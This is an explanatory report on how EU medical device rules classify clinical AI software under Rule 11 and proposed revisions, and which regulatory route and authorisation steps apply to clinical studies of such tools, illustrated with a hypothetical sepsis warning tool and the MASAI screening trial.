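The critics have a good point. The Medical Device Coordination Group does not regard telemedicine software that only transfers and displays monitoring data as a device, so it seems odd that a similar function should need a notified body once the product does count as a device. But the clause refers to software that provides information, and does not require the software to have produced that information.

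The ruling has limited authority because it came in proceedings for interim relief and courts in other member states need not follow it. Its practical effect in Germany may still be considerable, because it shows that a manufacturer's choice of class I can lead to a court order even if no authority has objected. CMS says the rule tends to be interpreted broadly in German practice.

### The Commission's proposed wording

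The 2025 proposal would replace Rule 11. As COCIR quotes it, the new rule covers software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves to diagnose, treat, prevent, monitor or predict a disease or condition, among similar purposes. Such software would be class I unless one of these descriptions fits:

- **Class III:** the output is for a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
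- **Class IIb:** the output is for a serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, or it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
- **Class IIa:** the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives clinical management in a serious situation, or it informs clinical management in a critical or serious situation.

The proposal would largely turn the guidance's matrix into law. "Drive" and "inform", now terms in a non-binding document, would become legal tests. The proposal would also lower the starting point from class IIa to class I and remove the separate clause on monitoring.

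It is unclear whether any software would stay in class I. COCIR thinks not, because the words "in a non-serious situation" appear to put every tool for a mild condition in class IIa. Tools for serious and critical conditions are already in class IIa or higher, so no software would be left in class I.

The non-serious description can be read more generously, as covering only software that treats or diagnoses a mild condition. The proposed class III description has to be read with the same limit. It does not mention treating or diagnosing, but in the matrix a critical situation leads to class III only if the software does one of these. Without the limit, the description would also cover software that drives critical care, which a separate description puts in class IIb. If the non-serious description is limited in the same way, software that only drives or informs the care of a mild condition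 would be class I. This fits the IMDRF framework, which puts both kinds of software in its lowest risk category.

The generous reading fits the text as a whole better, but the requirement to apply the strictest matching clause supports a stricter one. A cautious notified body could say that software driving critical care is also "in a critical situation" and belongs in class III. Al Khayat, a Commission official quoted by RAPS, acknowledged that putting a matrix into words is complicated.

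Under the proposal, the migraine app would be in class I on a generous reading, because it predicts a mild condition without diagnosing it, and in class IIa on COCIR's reading. The note-writing assistant would still be in class IIa or IIb, depending on whether a list of diagnoses informs or drives clinical management. The stroke reader would stay in class III.

Under the Commission's draft, the case for putting the sepsis tool in class IIb would be stronger, because the law itself would place software that drives critical care there. But an assessor who thinks the tool diagnoses sepsis, or who applies the class III description literally, would still put it in class III. The draft would therefore do little to lower the risk class of tools for dangerous conditions.

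### Who wants which wording

The European Commission argues that several MDR requirements are out of proportion to the risks of the devices, and that the resulting costs may lead manufacturers to withdraw products. Al Khayat told RAPS that the aims for software are to match the class more closely to clinical risk, avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients, and align the EU with the IMDRF.

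COCIR supports those aims but not the wording. It points out that the IMDRF published a newer document in 2025, which relies less on "inform" and "drive" and more on who controls and oversees the software. The Commission's own staff paper recommended aligning with the 2025 document, but the draft rule follows the 2014 one.

COCIR also objects that the terms "inform" and "drive" overlap. Software often produces a single conclusion, so on a strict reading it never "provides options" and always drives. A maker could also write "informs" into the intended purpose and so choose the software's class. COCIR says the distinction would decide whether software stays in class I, but the draft doesn't support that claim, because both informing and driving lead to class IIa in a serious situation. The distinction matters in critical situations, where it separates class IIa from IIb, as it already does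 for the note-writing assistant.

The objection to "risk of causing" is stronger. COCIR notes that the phrase could refer to risk from the software's output, the disease, the surrounding situation or the whole chain of use. This matters for the sepsis tool because sepsis can be fatal whatever the software does. If the phrase refers to risk from the disease, every sepsis tool meets that part of the test. If it refers to risk from the output, an assessor must work out what would follow from a wrong or missing warning.

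Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, likewise calls for a rule that prevents systematic classification into higher risk classes.

COCIR would replace the distinction between informing and driving with a test of whether a healthcare professional oversees the output. All software for non-serious situations would be class I. With professional oversight, software for serious or critical situations would be class IIa. Without it, the class would be IIb for serious situations and III for critical ones. The effect on the four tools would be much greater than that of the Commission's draft:

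| Tool | Rule 11 in force | Commission's draft | COCIR's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine forecast | IIa | I or IIa | I |
| Note-writing assistant that suggests diagnoses | IIa or IIb | IIa or IIb | IIa |
| Stroke scan reader | III | III | IIa |
| Sepsis warning | IIb or III | IIb or III | IIa |

COCIR would prefer to drop class III for independent software. It argues that software usually causes harm only through someone's later action, and that hardware that diagnosed a stroke or melanoma would only be in class IIb. Class III devices also generally need a clinical investigation. COCIR considers this a poor fit for diagnostic software because a study of existing data may give stronger evidence. That argument is more convincing for software that reads scans than for software that warns ward staff. Stored records can show whether the sepsis tool would have recognised past cases, but not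 whether nurses respond to it in time.

Oversight is easier to check than the difference between informing and driving, because an auditor can see whether a doctor must approve an output. But COCIR defines oversight broadly enough to include both a doctor who approves every drug dose and one who approves none but monitors the software's performance over time, for instance on a dashboard. A program could therefore act on critically ill patients without anyone confirming its individual outputs and still be class IIa. Oversight also works better against false alarms than against missed cases, because the nurse has nothing to review when the sepsis tool raises no alert. And since the test depends on how the maker intends people to use the software, makers could get around it by wording that intended use carefully, much as COCIR fears they would with "inform".

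In its *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), CPME, which represents Europe's national medical associations, opposes relaxing the clinical evidence requirements for makers of high-risk devices. It cites a finding that high-risk devices approved through flexible EU routes were 2.9 times more likely to have safety alerts and recalls than similar devices in the United States. The figure comes from a cohort study published in 2016, before the MDR, so it is evidence about the old directives rather than about Rule 11.

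CPME also opposes the Commission's plan to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, because it would remove safeguards such as the Act's requirements on human oversight. If lawmakers removed those requirements and also adopted COCIR's proposal to lower the class of software because a professional oversees it, fewer rules would ensure that the oversight was real.

Parliament's public health committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, so the core of the new Rule 11 probably survived, but it is unclear from the RAPS summary whether the committee changed the rule's wording. After the vote, the TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection organisations, said that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety and warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, just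 as COCIR's members have an interest in avoiding them.

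## Which legal route a study of an AI tool must take

The sepsis team knows that its tool is a device, probably in class IIb, but doesn't yet know whether the tool helps patients. The rules for a study to find out depend on whether it counts as a clinical investigation and, if so, which articles of the MDR govern it.

A study outside the definition needs no application under the MDR, although national research law and data protection law still apply. The route for a study inside it depends on whether the tool has a CE mark, how the study uses the tool and what the sponsor will do with the results. The Medical Device Coordination Group explains the options in MDCG 2021-6, a set of questions and answers that it revised in December 2023. The group says the sponsor is responsible for choosing the route, encourages sponsors to write down their reasons, and suggests consulting the national authority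 when in doubt.

### The parts of the definition

The definition in section 1 has three parts to check: a device, a human subject, and the aim of assessing safety or performance. Performance means the device's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which for the sepsis tool is picking out ward patients who need prompt assessment.

Software can count as a device while it is still being developed. The Norwegian medicines agency, DMP, applies the MDR because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area. In its webinar slides *Programvare som medisinsk utstyr* (2025), it says that collecting raw data for a future device does not yet involve a device, but that training or validating an existing algorithm does. The Belgian agency, FAMHP, takes a similar view of prototypes in its *Guideline Submission Processes of Clinical Investigations according to MDR in Belgium* (2026), with an exception for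 products built only to demonstrate a working principle for academic purposes, with no plan to turn them into devices. In Belgium, a "research use only" label does not prevent a product from counting as a device if the study uses it for a medical purpose.

The study's aim matters because many studies use devices without examining them. A drug trial that records blood pressure is not an investigation of the blood pressure monitor. Similarly, a trial of a new antibiotic could use a CE-marked sepsis tool to find patients without falling under the MDR's rules on investigations. If the researchers add an endpoint on how many cases the tool caught, they are also investigating the tool. CCMO's *Clinical investigations definition and framework* adds that studies outside the MDR may still come under the Dutch act on medical research with human subjects.

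If an AI tool has no CE mark and is not in-house or custom-made, a clinical investigation is usually the only lawful way to use it on patients. A team can't avoid the rules by removing the safety and performance endpoints from its study. Belgium's regulator, FAMHP, therefore tells sponsors who have no suitable CE-marked alternative to add such endpoints.

The requirement for a human subject is the hardest to apply to AI, because software can analyse a patient's data without anyone having contact with the patient.

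### Tests on stored records

The sepsis team would not be conducting a clinical investigation if it ran its software on the records of patients discharged last year to count how many sepsis cases the software would have flagged and how early. The Medical Device Coordination Group reasons that the data already exist, so the analysis cannot change anyone's treatment or increase their risk.

The group wrote as if the patients had already been exposed to the device, which isn't true when a new algorithm is run on old records. But its reasons apply at least as well in that case. DMP reaches the same result more directly, by saying that a study does not involve human subjects if it uses only retrospective data and has no effect on participants. FAMHP also puts retrospective studies outside the MDR, along with performance tests on "fake datasets", because invented data don't come from study participants.

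The group accepts that data from retrospective studies may still form part of the clinical evaluation for a CE mark in appropriate circumstances.

A study can unintentionally stop being retrospective. The Brussels university hospital Saint-Luc (2025) gives its researchers a flow chart for checking whether they will use only data already in the patient's chart before the ethics committee or the authority approves the study. A database that keeps adding new admissions while the study runs would not meet this condition. The protocol should therefore specify a last discharge date for included patients that falls before the approval.

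### Reader studies on old images

In a reader study, doctors interpret a set of old scans with and without the software, and the researchers compare both sets of answers with the known diagnoses. Makers of imaging AI like this design because it measures how well doctors perform when they use the software. The patients whose scans are used finished their care long ago, so the study is retrospective for them.

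The researchers do, however, collect new answers from the doctors for the study, so someone could argue that the doctors are the human subjects. DMP says that a study involves subjects if it collects data from them prospectively, and the Medical Device Coordination Group notes that the performance of some devices relates to the user.

MDCG 2021-6 has no question on reader studies. Its closest answer concerns usability tests, in which users try out a product's controls and displays. Under the guidance, such a test can count as a clinical investigation, depending on its scope, its purpose and how it exposes people to the device. The case for treating it as one is stronger if the device poses a risk to users, or if poor usability could endanger patients or users.

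A radiologist who reads old scans in an office faces almost no risk, and mistakes do not affect patients. By the group's reasoning, most reader studies should therefore fall outside the definition of a clinical investigation, but this is an inference from its answer to a different question. The argument fails if the scans belong to current patients and the readers' answers can reach the medical record. For usability tests that involve people, the group expects makers to record in the technical documentation why the test is not a clinical investigation. Anyone running a reader study would be wise to do the same.

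The sepsis team could run a similar exercise on a simulated ward, where nurses respond to warnings about invented patients. The team would learn whether nurses notice and understand the warnings before any real patient depends on them. The group recommends such early usability tests, which limit people's exposure to risks from the device.

### Silent testing

In silent testing, the tool runs on current patients' data, but the people treating them don't see its output, so it doesn't affect the patients' care. The sepsis team might connect its software to the live record for three months, store every warning, and later compare the warnings with the cases that doctors diagnosed. A silent test can reveal problems that don't show up in archived data, such as laboratory results that reach the software too late or a data feed that drops readings.

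MDCG 2021-6 has no question on silent testing. The answer has to come from general tests, and these point in different directions.

The group's reasons for excluding retrospective studies mostly apply to a silent test too, because the test doesn't affect treatment or add any risk from the device. But one of those reasons is that the data "have already been generated", which isn't true of a silent test.

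According to DMP, a study in Norway involves human subjects if it collects data from them prospectively or if its data will affect them. A silent test does not meet the second condition. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because the software only copies readings that nurses take anyway. But DMP clearly excludes only studies that use retrospective data alone, so the cautious reading is that a silent test does involve human subjects.

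DMP is more lenient with CE-marked tools. It does not count a study as assessing performance or safety if the purpose is to validate a method or try out a CE-marked tool before introducing it in the clinic. A Norwegian hospital that has bought a sepsis tool can therefore run it silently for a month before clinicians start using it, without starting a clinical investigation. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, encourages this kind of check. Its *Clinical validation* warns that a CE mark does not guarantee good results with a hospital's own patients and equipment, and accepts validation on either old or live data.

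Belgium looks stricter. FAMHP calls a study retrospective if the participants' baseline information, their exposure to the device and their outcomes all come from existing information collected for other purposes. The readings in a silent test partly fit this definition because nurses take them for ordinary care. But the outcomes don't, because the test begins before anyone knows which patients will develop sepsis. The agency also says that a prospective study assessing the performance of a CE-marked device is a clinical investigation. On that reading, the trial run that a Norwegian hospital can treat as routine preparation would be a clinical investigation in Belgium, though it would usually need approval only from an ethics committee.

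Whether a silent test counts as a clinical investigation matters most for a tool without a CE mark. If it does, each participant or a legal representative must give informed consent, which is a heavy demand on a ward of acutely ill patients who won't notice the software. The rules mainly exist to protect people from what a device might do to them, which favours leaving silent tests out. Their wording gives less support for this, because it refers to studies involving human subjects without mentioning whether those subjects are at risk. Until the Medical Device Coordination Group settles this, a sponsor should get the national authority's view in writing, and plan for a clinical investigation if it can't get one.

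The team can also avoid the problem by waiting until patients have gone home and then running the software on their stored records, feeding in each reading in its original order. If the records predate the approval, this is a retrospective study under the Belgian, Norwegian and Saint-Luc tests. The team can test the live connection separately with invented patients. It would learn most of what it could from a silent test, but would still miss some faults that only appear when real data arrive on a busy ward.

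During a silent test, the tool's output must also not affect patient care. If a researcher sees a high score and phones the ward, the study has affected a patient, and even the lenient reading no longer applies. The protocol should specify who can see the output and when.

### Use in live care

If nurses can see the tool's warnings and the team is assessing how well it works, the study is a clinical investigation, even if it lasts only two weeks on one ward and a doctor makes every decision.

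Calling a project a pilot or quality improvement doesn't change whether it is a clinical investigation under the MDR. Sykehuset i Vestfold, a Norwegian hospital, treats AI development projects, including pilot studies, as health research if their main purpose is to produce new knowledge about health or disease. The test under the MDR is different, so a project that a hospital doesn't regard as research can still be a clinical investigation. According to Helsedirektoratet's *Regulations governing the use of AI systems*, Norwegian organisations should apply to both the medicines agency and the regional ethics committee for clinical trials of AI without a CE mark.

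### Article 62: testing a tool on the way to a CE mark

The sepsis team's main plan is to show the warnings to nurses and use the results to get a CE mark, so the study falls under Article 62. This article covers investigations done as part of the clinical evaluation for conformity assessment. Such a study may examine whether the device performs as its maker specifies, whether it has the clinical benefits the maker states, or whether it is safe and any side-effects are acceptable. All the MDR rules on investigations then apply, including the requirement to submit an application to the competent authority.

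The hospital might show nurses the same warnings from the tool, which still has no CE mark, only to learn whether early warnings shorten the wait for antibiotics. If it has no plan to certify anything, the study falls under Article 82, which covers other clinical investigations.

The legal route depends on how the data will be used, even when a university runs the study. German law makes this explicit. According to *Notification of Other Clinical Investigations according to Art. 82 par. 1 MDR*, from the German federal authority BfArM, an "other clinical investigation" must not be part of the planned development of a device by a "current or future manufacturer". A hospital that hopes to certify its tool in three years is a future manufacturer, even if its study looks academic now.

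Authorities disagree about which route an early pilot should take. The Medical Device Coordination Group says that a first small study of a new device should generally follow Article 62, and recommends that route in cases of doubt. *Clinical investigations of devices*, from the Finnish agency Fimea, gives "an early pilot phase investigation with a non-CE marked device" as an example of an Article 82 study. The two positions are partly compatible, because the Finnish example applies only if the results will not be used for conformity assessment. But the group also says that manufacturers should consider pilot data in the clinical evaluation, even though those data are rarely enough for a CE mark. A team that plans to certify its tool therefore probably cannot promise to leave its pilot data out of that assessment.

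Since June 2026, FAMHP has warned sponsors that they cannot use data from an Article 82 study to demonstrate conformity, and cannot convert the data to that use later. Results published in a peer-reviewed journal may serve as supporting evidence, but the agency says this is generally not sufficient. A sepsis team that chose Article 82 in Belgium to save time, and later wanted to demonstrate conformity, might have to repeat the trial.

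The Belgian position is odd because a study of old records, which needs no authorisation under the MDR, can feed into the clinical evaluation, while a careful Article 82 trial on real patients can serve only as supporting evidence. The MDR's definition of clinical data includes clinical investigations of the device and does not specify a legal route, so a notified body elsewhere might give such a trial more weight, but teams should not rely on this when designing a study.

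### Article 74: testing a tool that already has a CE mark

Suppose instead that a company sells a CE-marked sepsis tool for adult wards, and the hospital wants to study it. The sponsor must first compare the study plan with the tool's intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group suggests comparing the patients, conditions, users and procedures.

If a hospital tests an AI tool with a CE mark for adults on a children's ward, and the company wants to add children to the label, Article 74(2) applies. The study must then follow the rules for devices without a CE mark, including Article 62, so the existing mark exempts the sponsor from very little. If nobody intends to use the results for certification, the study comes under Article 82 instead.

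Changing the software can take a device outside the scope of its CE mark, just as changing the patients can. FAMHP describes a trial of a new signal-processing method in a CE-marked cochlear implant, a hearing device. The mark covers the implant but not the new software, so the agency treats the device as being used outside its approved scope. By the same logic, a sponsor that retrains the sepsis model on local data can't rely on the old version's mark when it tests the new one. The Medical Device Coordination Group also warns that modifications may invalidate a CE mark. Suppliers update software often, so the study plan should specify the exact version and how the study will handle an update partway through.

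If the tool stays on adult wards and its software is unchanged, the company runs the study as post-market clinical follow-up, the planned collection of clinical data on a device already in use. In this study, a nurse takes an extra blood sample every six hours to check each warning. Drawing this blood is invasive and isn't part of the tool's normal use, so Article 74(1) applies, and the sponsor must notify the member state at least 30 days before the study starts. The notification contains the same documents as an Article 62 application, so it involves nearly as much paperwork.

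Procedures that are merely burdensome also trigger Article 74(1). The Medical Device Coordination Group counts pain, discomfort, fear, possible complications and disruption of daily life as burdens, and judges them mostly from the point of view of the person who bears them. Belgium publishes lists of procedures that do and do not qualify. Its medicines regulator, FAMHP, gives the example of a CT scan every two years, which is burdensome if patients would not otherwise have it.

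Only procedures added to normal use count. If the sepsis tool raises a false alarm and the doctor orders a blood test, the test doesn't count even though the device prompted it, because the ward would respond to any warning that way. The extra six-hourly sample counts because it is taken only for the study.

If the company drops the extra samples, its study falls under Article 82 instead. An independent university study of the tool also falls under Article 82, because the Medical Device Coordination Group applies Article 74(1) only to the manufacturer's own follow-up.

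### Article 82 and its national additions

Article 82 imposes a core set of duties from Article 62. The study must protect participants, produce scientifically valid data, and undergo scientific and ethical review. An ethics committee's refusal stops the study if it applies nationwide. Participants or their legal representatives must give informed consent, and the sponsor must protect vulnerable people and every participant's privacy. The device must meet the general safety and performance requirements, apart from the aspects under study. The investigators must be suitably qualified, and a sponsor from outside the EU needs a representative or contact person inside it.

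The core does not require the member state to authorise the study. Each country decides whether to add that requirement or something else, so the procedure for the same study can differ greatly between countries. The table shows who must act before an Article 82 study can start, according to FAMHP, Fimea and BfArM. It leaves out in-house devices, which have their own procedure in Belgium.

| Study of a sepsis tool | Belgium | Finland | Germany |
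|---|---|---|---|
| No CE mark, scientific question only | Agency and ethics committee give a joint opinion | Agency authorises | Ethics committee approves, then sponsor notifies agency |
| CE-marked, used outside its purpose, results not for certification | Agency and ethics committee give a joint opinion | Agency authorises | Ethics committee approves, then sponsor notifies agency |
| CE-marked, used within its purpose, independent study with extra blood samples | Ethics committee approves | Agency authorises | Ethics committee approves, then sponsor notifies agency |
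| CE-marked, used within its purpose, independent study with no added procedures | Ethics committee approves | Agency authorises | Exempt from both steps |

The exemption in the last row comes from section 47(3) of Germany's device act, the MPDG. It applies if the device has a CE mark, the study stays within the intended purpose, and participants undergo no additional invasive or burdensome procedures. The sponsor then doesn't need the ethics committee's approval under the device act or have to notify the authority.

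BfArM points out that researchers must still seek an ethics committee's advice under the professional rules for doctors, and that the exemption does not remove duties under other laws. Those duties include the core requirements of Article 82, because a national act cannot override an EU regulation. A German hospital comparing two CE-marked sepsis tools on its wards would therefore skip two procedures but would still have to give its patients the protections in the MDR, including consent.

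The exemption makes sense for software that a hospital could already lawfully use without studying it, because requiring a full application to measure the results would discourage hospitals from measuring them. Finland accepts this drawback so that a single office knows about every investigation.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening on about 106,000 women, and it shows how much can depend on a start date. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results. The researchers randomly assigned women who came for routine screening to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and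 marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, without more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, a difference that Gommers and colleagues found was not statistically significant. The trial still succeeded because it was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure. The medical news site ecancer reported in January 2026 that earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

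MASAI meets the definition of a clinical investigation. The software's score determined how many radiologists read a woman's mammogram, and the researchers measured how well the software and radiologists performed together. A retrospective study, in which the software is run on stored mammograms, would not have shown how radiologists behave when a real patient depends on their answer.

The software was Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, and it already had a CE mark. The trial began in April 2021, about six weeks before the MDR applied, so it started under the 1993 directive. Article 15 of that directive required sponsors to notify the authorities of clinical investigations, but exempted CE-marked devices unless the study used them for a different purpose.

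Recruitment continued until December 2022, so most of the women joined after the law changed. The Medical Device Coordination Group says investigations that had already started under the directives could continue, with serious adverse events reported under the MDR's rules from 26 May 2021. It left national authorities to decide what counted as having started.

If the same trial began today, the sponsor would first have to check whether Transpara's intended purpose includes deciding which mammograms need one reader and which need two. This is a different use from helping a radiologist read an image. If the instructions cover this use, the trial would stay within the intended purpose. It would also add no invasive or burdensome procedure, because the women have the mammogram they came for, and any further tests after a suspicious result are part of ordinary screening. As an academic study outside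 the maker's follow-up programme, the trial would then fall under Article 82 and Sweden's national rules. In Germany, it would qualify for the exemption.

If the instructions don't cover the sorting, the trial uses the software outside its intended purpose. Article 74(2) and the full rules of Article 62 would then apply if the company wanted to use the results to support a broader label. Otherwise the trial would remain under Article 82, but without the German exemption.

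Consent might cause more trouble than the choice of article. The women in MASAI received information about the trial with their screening invitation and took part unless they opted out. Article 82 requires informed consent as set out in Article 63, in a written document that the participant signs and dates. The MDR has no simpler form of consent for large trials that add little risk. A sponsor who wanted to repeat MASAI under today's rules would have to plan for about 106,000 signatures or persuade the authorities that the law permits a simpler form.

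## Preparing and authorising a study of a tool without a CE mark

To test its sepsis tool under Article 62, the hospital must apply to the competent authority of the country where the study will run. Most of the work comes before the application, because the hospital must show that the software is fit to try on patients even though its benefit is still unknown.

### What goes into the application

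The list of documents is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745, Annex XV* (2017). The main ones are:

| Document | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Application form | Sponsor, maker, device and risk class, countries, dates, a summary of the plan, and evidence that the investigator and site can carry it out |
| Clinical investigation plan | Aims, design, choice of patients, statistics, monitoring, safety reporting and care after the study |
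| Investigator's brochure | Intended purpose, class and classification rule, instructions, test results including software verification and validation, existing clinical data and known risks |
| Statement of conformity | The maker's signed declaration that the device meets the general safety and performance requirements, apart from the aspects under study |
| Proof of insurance | Insurance or another form of compensation for participants who are injured |
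| Consent documents | The patient information sheet and consent form |
| Data protection arrangements | Measures against unauthorised access or loss, and a plan for a data breach |

Depending on national law, the sponsor attaches the ethics committee's opinion or sends it later.

The clinical investigation plan is what most researchers call a protocol. Under Annex XV, the study must be able to "confirm or refute" the maker's claims, and its main endpoint must be clinically relevant. If the hospital claims that its tool leads to earlier treatment, it could measure the time until patients with sepsis receive antibiotics. Counting the warnings nurses open would not test that claim. The study also needs enough of the intended users, in a setting like the one where they will normally use the device. Two research nurses who handle every warning would not be enough, because the tool is for ordinary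 ward nurses.

The form must refer to the clinical evaluation plan, which sets out how the maker will gather and assess the evidence for the CE mark. A university team may not have thought about that plan yet. The sponsor must also appoint a monitor, independent of the study site, to check that the study follows its protocol. Since the hospital is both the sponsor and the site, a colleague from the ward can't do this. The hospital's own trials office may not be independent enough either, so an outside monitor is safer.

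Some of the requirements seem written for physical devices. For example, the plan must explain how the sponsor controls access to the device and gets unused devices back. For the sepsis tool, the equivalent is a record of which version is running and who can switch it on, and a date for disabling it. Article 72 also requires a procedure for recalling the device immediately in an emergency. On a ward, this could be an off switch that the night staff know how to use.

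The Medical Device Coordination Group publishes templates for the application but tells sponsors to check national requirements too. For example, CCMO's *Product information* requires sponsors in the Netherlands to submit an "investigational medical device dossier" with the brochure. Annex XV itself requires sponsors to submit the detailed technical documentation only if the authority asks for it. The team should have this documentation ready anyway, because a request can pause the time limit for the authority's decision.

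### The two editions of ISO 14155

ISO 14155, the international standard for good clinical practice in device studies, includes detailed annexes on the investigation plan, the brochure and the final report. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2024-3* (2024) strongly recommends the 2020 edition but does not treat it as mandatory. Where the standard and the MDR differ, the MDR takes precedence.

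The fourth edition of ISO's *Clinical investigation of medical devices for human subjects* (2026) replaced the 2020 edition in March 2026. On 28 January 2026, the European Commission (2026) had listed the 2020 edition, with a 2024 amendment, as a harmonised standard, so authorities must presume that a sponsor who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The new edition will have the same effect only once the EU's Official Journal cites it, according to the European version published by Slovenia's standards institute, SIST (2026). The European Commission's July draft, *Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), would list the new edition and remove the old one 18 months later.

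The new edition sets no formal transition period. In *ISO 14155:2026 is here*, Nyåkern, who represents Sweden on the committee that wrote the standard, advises sponsors to use it from the start of new studies and to update ongoing studies when they make significant changes to them. This is sensible, because most of its changes clarify the 2020 edition or add to it. But until the Official Journal lists the new edition, a sponsor should also record how its plan meets the old one. Article 71 requires authorities to check whether the sponsor's safety measures follow harmonised standards or protect participants equally well.

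Several of the changes affect the sepsis study. If the sponsor chooses not to have a data monitoring committee, which reviews safety and interim results during the study, it must now explain why in the plan. It must also consider having a clinical events committee, whose independent experts classify what happened to patients. Such a committee would help the sepsis team because doctors often disagree about whether a patient had sepsis and when it began. The experts could judge each case without knowing whether the tool had raised a warning.

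The new edition also tightens the rules on who may join a study. If a doctor wants to include a 17-year-old in a study for adults, the sponsor must amend the plan. Under the 2020 edition, sponsors handled such exceptions as deviations, according to Nyåkern, although Annex XV already required the plan to prohibit waivers.

An optional annex introduces "estimands", which are precise definitions of the effect a study is meant to measure. The team has to decide in advance how to count cases such as a doctor starting antibiotics before the tool raises a warning, or a patient moving to intensive care, because different choices can give different results from the same data. Nyåkern recommends estimands particularly for complex studies, including those of software.

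### Meeting the safety requirements before the study

Article 62(4)(l) is probably the hardest condition for a research team to meet. It requires that the device already meet all applicable general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR, apart from the aspects that the study covers. For those aspects, the sponsor must have taken "every precaution" to protect participants.

The exception applies only to what the study tests. The sepsis study tests whether warnings lead to earlier treatment, and how often the tool misses cases or raises false alarms on a working ward. Before the first patient joins, the team must have dealt with other faults, such as confusing two patients with the same surname or misreading a laboratory value that arrives in a different unit.

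The team also cannot wait until the study ends to assess the tool's accuracy. Taking every precaution would include testing the model on stored records first, keeping the nurses' usual rounds during the study, and stopping the study if missed cases exceed a preset limit.

Annex I requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management, information security, verification and validation. Research code rarely meets this standard when a study is first proposed. It may consist of a few scripts on one researcher's account and use outside code libraries that update automatically. The team might not know which version produced the results in its published paper.

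In a documented **software life cycle**, the team writes down what the software must do, tests each requirement, controls every change and keeps a list of known faults and outside libraries. The usual standard is IEC 62304. For a machine-learning model, the team should also record where the training data came from and which data it kept back for testing. It then freezes one version for the study and describes that version in the application.

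The usual standard for **risk management** is ISO 14971. The team lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each hazard is, reduces the risks and judges the risk that remains. For the sepsis tool, the hazards include a missed case, a warning beside the wrong name, and so many false alarms that nurses begin to ignore them. A data feed that stops overnight may be worse than a visible crash, because an empty screen looks the same as a ward without sepsis. The team could reduce that risk by showing the time of the last update and a message when data are missing.

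For **usability testing**, the team can use the simulated ward described in section 4. The relevant standard, EN 62366-1, counts the accompanying documents as part of the user interface, so the team should test the instructions as well as the screen.

Cybersecurity matters because the tool connects to live patient records. Annex I requires the maker to specify the hardware, network and security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. The team should give the tool only the access it needs, log changes to the warning threshold, and agree with the IT department on who installs security updates during the study. A security update changes the software, so the team has to check whether it affects the results.

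The device's label must also include the words "exclusively for clinical investigation". For ward software, the team could display them on the screen.

No notified body checks any of this before the study. The maker signs the statement of conformity, and CCMO's *Manufacturer's statement on safety and performance of the medical device* provides a template for it. In the sepsis example, the hospital signs as maker and submits the statement as sponsor. Whoever signs should see the test records first, because for many devices the study can start before the authority has assessed them.

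### From submission to the first patient

Under Article 70, the authority has 10 days from receiving the application to say whether the study falls under the MDR and whether the file is complete. If something is missing, the authority gives the sponsor up to 10 days to supply it and can add 20 more. The application lapses if the sponsor doesn't reply in time. If the sponsor does reply, the authority has five days to check the reply. It can extend both the initial 10-day check and this five-day check by five days each.

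The "validation date" is the day the authority confirms that the file is complete. If the authority says nothing, the application counts as validated on the last day of the period.

When the study can start depends on the device's risk class and whether it is invasive. For class I devices and non-invasive devices in classes IIa and IIb, the sponsor can start immediately after validation, unless national law says otherwise. Software on a ward computer does not enter the body, so it is non-invasive. For class III devices and invasive devices in classes IIa and IIb, the sponsor must wait for authorisation. The authority has 45 days from validation to decide, plus 20 if it consults experts. If it asks the sponsor for more information, the deadline is suspended until the sponsor replies. At this stage, the sponsor cannot treat a missed deadline as approval. On either route, an ethics committee's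 refusal blocks the study if the refusal applies to the whole country.

When the authority weighs risks against benefits under Article 71, it examines the evidence of safety, the sample size, the comparison group and the endpoints. It must refuse authorisation if the file stays incomplete, if the study can't provide the evidence it is meant to, or if the study does not meet the conditions in Article 62. The sponsor can appeal a refusal.

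On the faster route, the study can start without this assessment. The authority may have checked only that the documents are there, which leaves the ethics committee as the only outside body to review the study's substance before patients join. The authority can still suspend or stop the study later under Article 76. The faster route saves time but relies heavily on the maker's signed statement.

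### A calendar for the sepsis tool

Suppose the hospital submits a complete application on Friday 8 January 2027. Suppose also that national law leaves the faster route open to class IIb devices, the ethics committee approves the study by the end of January, and the study runs for just under six months.

| Step | Class IIb | Class III |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital submits the application | 8 January 2027 | 8 January 2027 |
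| Authority validates it by | 18 January | 18 January |
| Hospital may start | Immediately after validation | On authorisation, due by 4 March |
| Authorisation due if experts are consulted | Not applicable | 24 March |
| First patient joins | 1 February | 8 March |
| Last patient's last visit | 28 July | 1 September |
| Hospital reports the end of the study by | 12 August | 16 September |
| Hospital submits the final report by | 28 July 2028 | 1 September 2028 |

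The class IIb schedule leaves two weeks after validation to train nurses. In class III, the hospital can train them while it waits.

An incomplete file delays both schedules. If the authority finds a gap on 18 January and the hospital takes the full 10 days to fill it, the authority has until 2 February to validate the application. If the tool is class IIb, the study could start straight after validation. If it is class III, authorisation would be due by 19 March, or by 8 April if the authority consults experts. If the authority and the hospital used every extension, validation alone could take until early March.

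Questions from the authority can also delay a class III study. Suppose the authority asks on 15 February how the team chose the warning threshold, and the team takes three weeks to answer. The deadline then moves from 4 March to 25 March. Explaining the threshold in the brochure is often faster, even if it delays the application by a week.

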